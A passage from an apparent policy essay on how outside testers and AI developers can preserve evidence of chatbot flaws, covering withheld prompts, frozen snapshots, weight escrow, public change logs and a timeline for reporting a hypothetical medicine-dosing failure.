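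The tester has to do a little extra work to run more trials. The most serious objection is that a developer that sees fewer examples may repair the flaw more slowly. To limit this, the tester should withhold only alternative wordings of the problem and report every kind of danger. If the only failure involving blood thinners is in the withheld set, it should be moved to the report. At least one evaluator, Transluce, already allows for withheld prompts in its disclosure policy.

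### Frozen snapshots and escrow

The developer could promise to freeze the relevant version as soon as it receives a credible report. It would save the system prompt, classifier settings, routing rules and retrieval settings, and note which weights were in use. It could then patch the live system within the hour. When it saved the copy, it would send the tester a hash of it, so that it could later show the copy had not changed.

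A frozen copy lets an authorised person ask the old system new questions, but the hash proves only that the copy has not changed since the freeze. An outsider still has to trust that the developer saved the system that was live, though the tester can partly check this by comparing the copy's failure rate with the original 15 percent.

The developer pays for the freeze. Storage should be cheap, since a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which costs roughly tens of dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Staff time is likely to cost more, particularly if thousands of people send in mistaken reports. A developer could avoid sorting through them by automatically saving a dated copy whenever it changes the configuration. The freeze raises few privacy concerns unless it includes a retrieval database with personal information. A saved version with a known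 jailbreak would need the same protection as the current model.

No major AI developer has publicly promised to freeze a version whenever it receives a flaw report. Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights comes closest. A tester can still ask for a freeze, and a developer that agrees in writing will find it harder to explain why it didn't keep a copy.

With escrow, an independent organisation would hold a copy of the model's weights and release it under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This would protect the evidence if the developer went bankrupt or deleted its own copy. Businesses have long used escrow for software source code, but there is no well-known example for the weights of a leading hosted model.

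The security objection is much stronger for escrow than for a freeze. The weights of a leading model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a thief could run them without any safeguards. Encrypting the copy would reduce the risk if the escrow organisation and the developer each held part of the key, so that neither could open it alone. Someone would still have to pay for secure storage, and for servers whenever an investigator wanted to run the model. That expense might be reasonable after several deaths, but for the dosing report, a frozen copy at the developer and a hash held elsewhere would provide most of the benefit.

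### A change log that credits the report

A public change log would leave a record even if the tester never published. An entry might read: "6 May: changed the safety classifier for questions about medicine doses, after an outside report received on 4 May." Abraham and Bucknall would also want the entry to name the affected version. The entry would show that the developer had received and acted on the report, but not how often the chatbot had failed or whether the fix worked.

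The log takes little effort to write, though the developer's lawyers may worry about admissions in it. For a jailbreak, the developer may have to delay the entry until it has checked similar prompts. A finder who fears retaliation may prefer the developer to credit a report number instead of a name. Developers do not yet regularly credit outside reports of behavioural flaws.

Outsiders should save dated copies of the log. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive copies of leading developers' safety documents and lists nine files that the companies replaced without changing the version label. Some of the differences were trivial, such as new punctuation or an added link, but readers needed both copies to find that out. A developer could prevent doubts about such changes by showing its corrections, as Anthropic does in its vulnerability ledger, where a mistaken advisory number remains visible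 with a line through it.

### The dosing report from start to finish

The live system is the only part of the evidence that will soon disappear, so the tester should do whatever needs it first and leave the rest until later. Running a question takes seconds, while grading an answer properly can take a pharmacist several minutes. A sensible order would be:

1. Capture. On the first morning, the tester runs the 200 questions and a second set of 200 rewordings, in the app as well as through the API if possible. A witness runs 20 questions from another account. Nobody needs to grade the second set yet.
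2. Commit. The tester puts everything in one file, hashes it and gets a timestamp. This takes a few minutes.
3. Notify. The same afternoon, the tester sends the developer the first 200 questions and answers, the request IDs, the hash and an intended publication date. The message asks the developer to repair the chatbot immediately and to save the old prompt, classifier settings, version details and relevant logs first. It does not have the legal force of an injured patient's preservation letter, but it puts the request on record. A copy goes to a coordinator or incident database.
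4. Retest. While the developer works, a pharmacist grades the second set without knowing which answers came from which version of the chatbot. When the developer announces a fix, or the answers appear to change, the tester runs both sets again.
5. Publish. Within a week of the notice, the tester publishes the file, the timestamp, both sets of results and the developer's response. If there has been no fix by then, the tester publishes the first results with a warning to ask a pharmacist about doses, and keeps the second set private for a later retest.

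The blinded grading works only if the pharmacist receives the answers from before and after the fix together. The tester may therefore have to publish preliminary counts and correct them later, which is better than making patients wait for final ones.

Testers can justify skipping the slow steps while the flaw is putting people in danger. On the invented figures used earlier, each day's delay in sending the report allows about 135 more dangerous answers. At that rate, a tester can justify spending a morning recording the chatbot's answers, but not a week looking for a notary. If a patient has already been hospitalized, or if the chatbot recommends a potentially fatal dose almost every time, the tester should write to the developer within the hour and attach whatever answers are ready. The tester can hash the file right after that and keep running questions until the fix arrives.

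The tester should also shorten the week before publication if the developer has not replied within a day and people are still at risk. In that case, the tester should publish a short warning that names the chatbot and the kind of question, then release the full record when it is ready. For a dangerous jailbreak, the finder should instead tell developers and a trusted government institute sooner, and keep the jailbreak text sealed.
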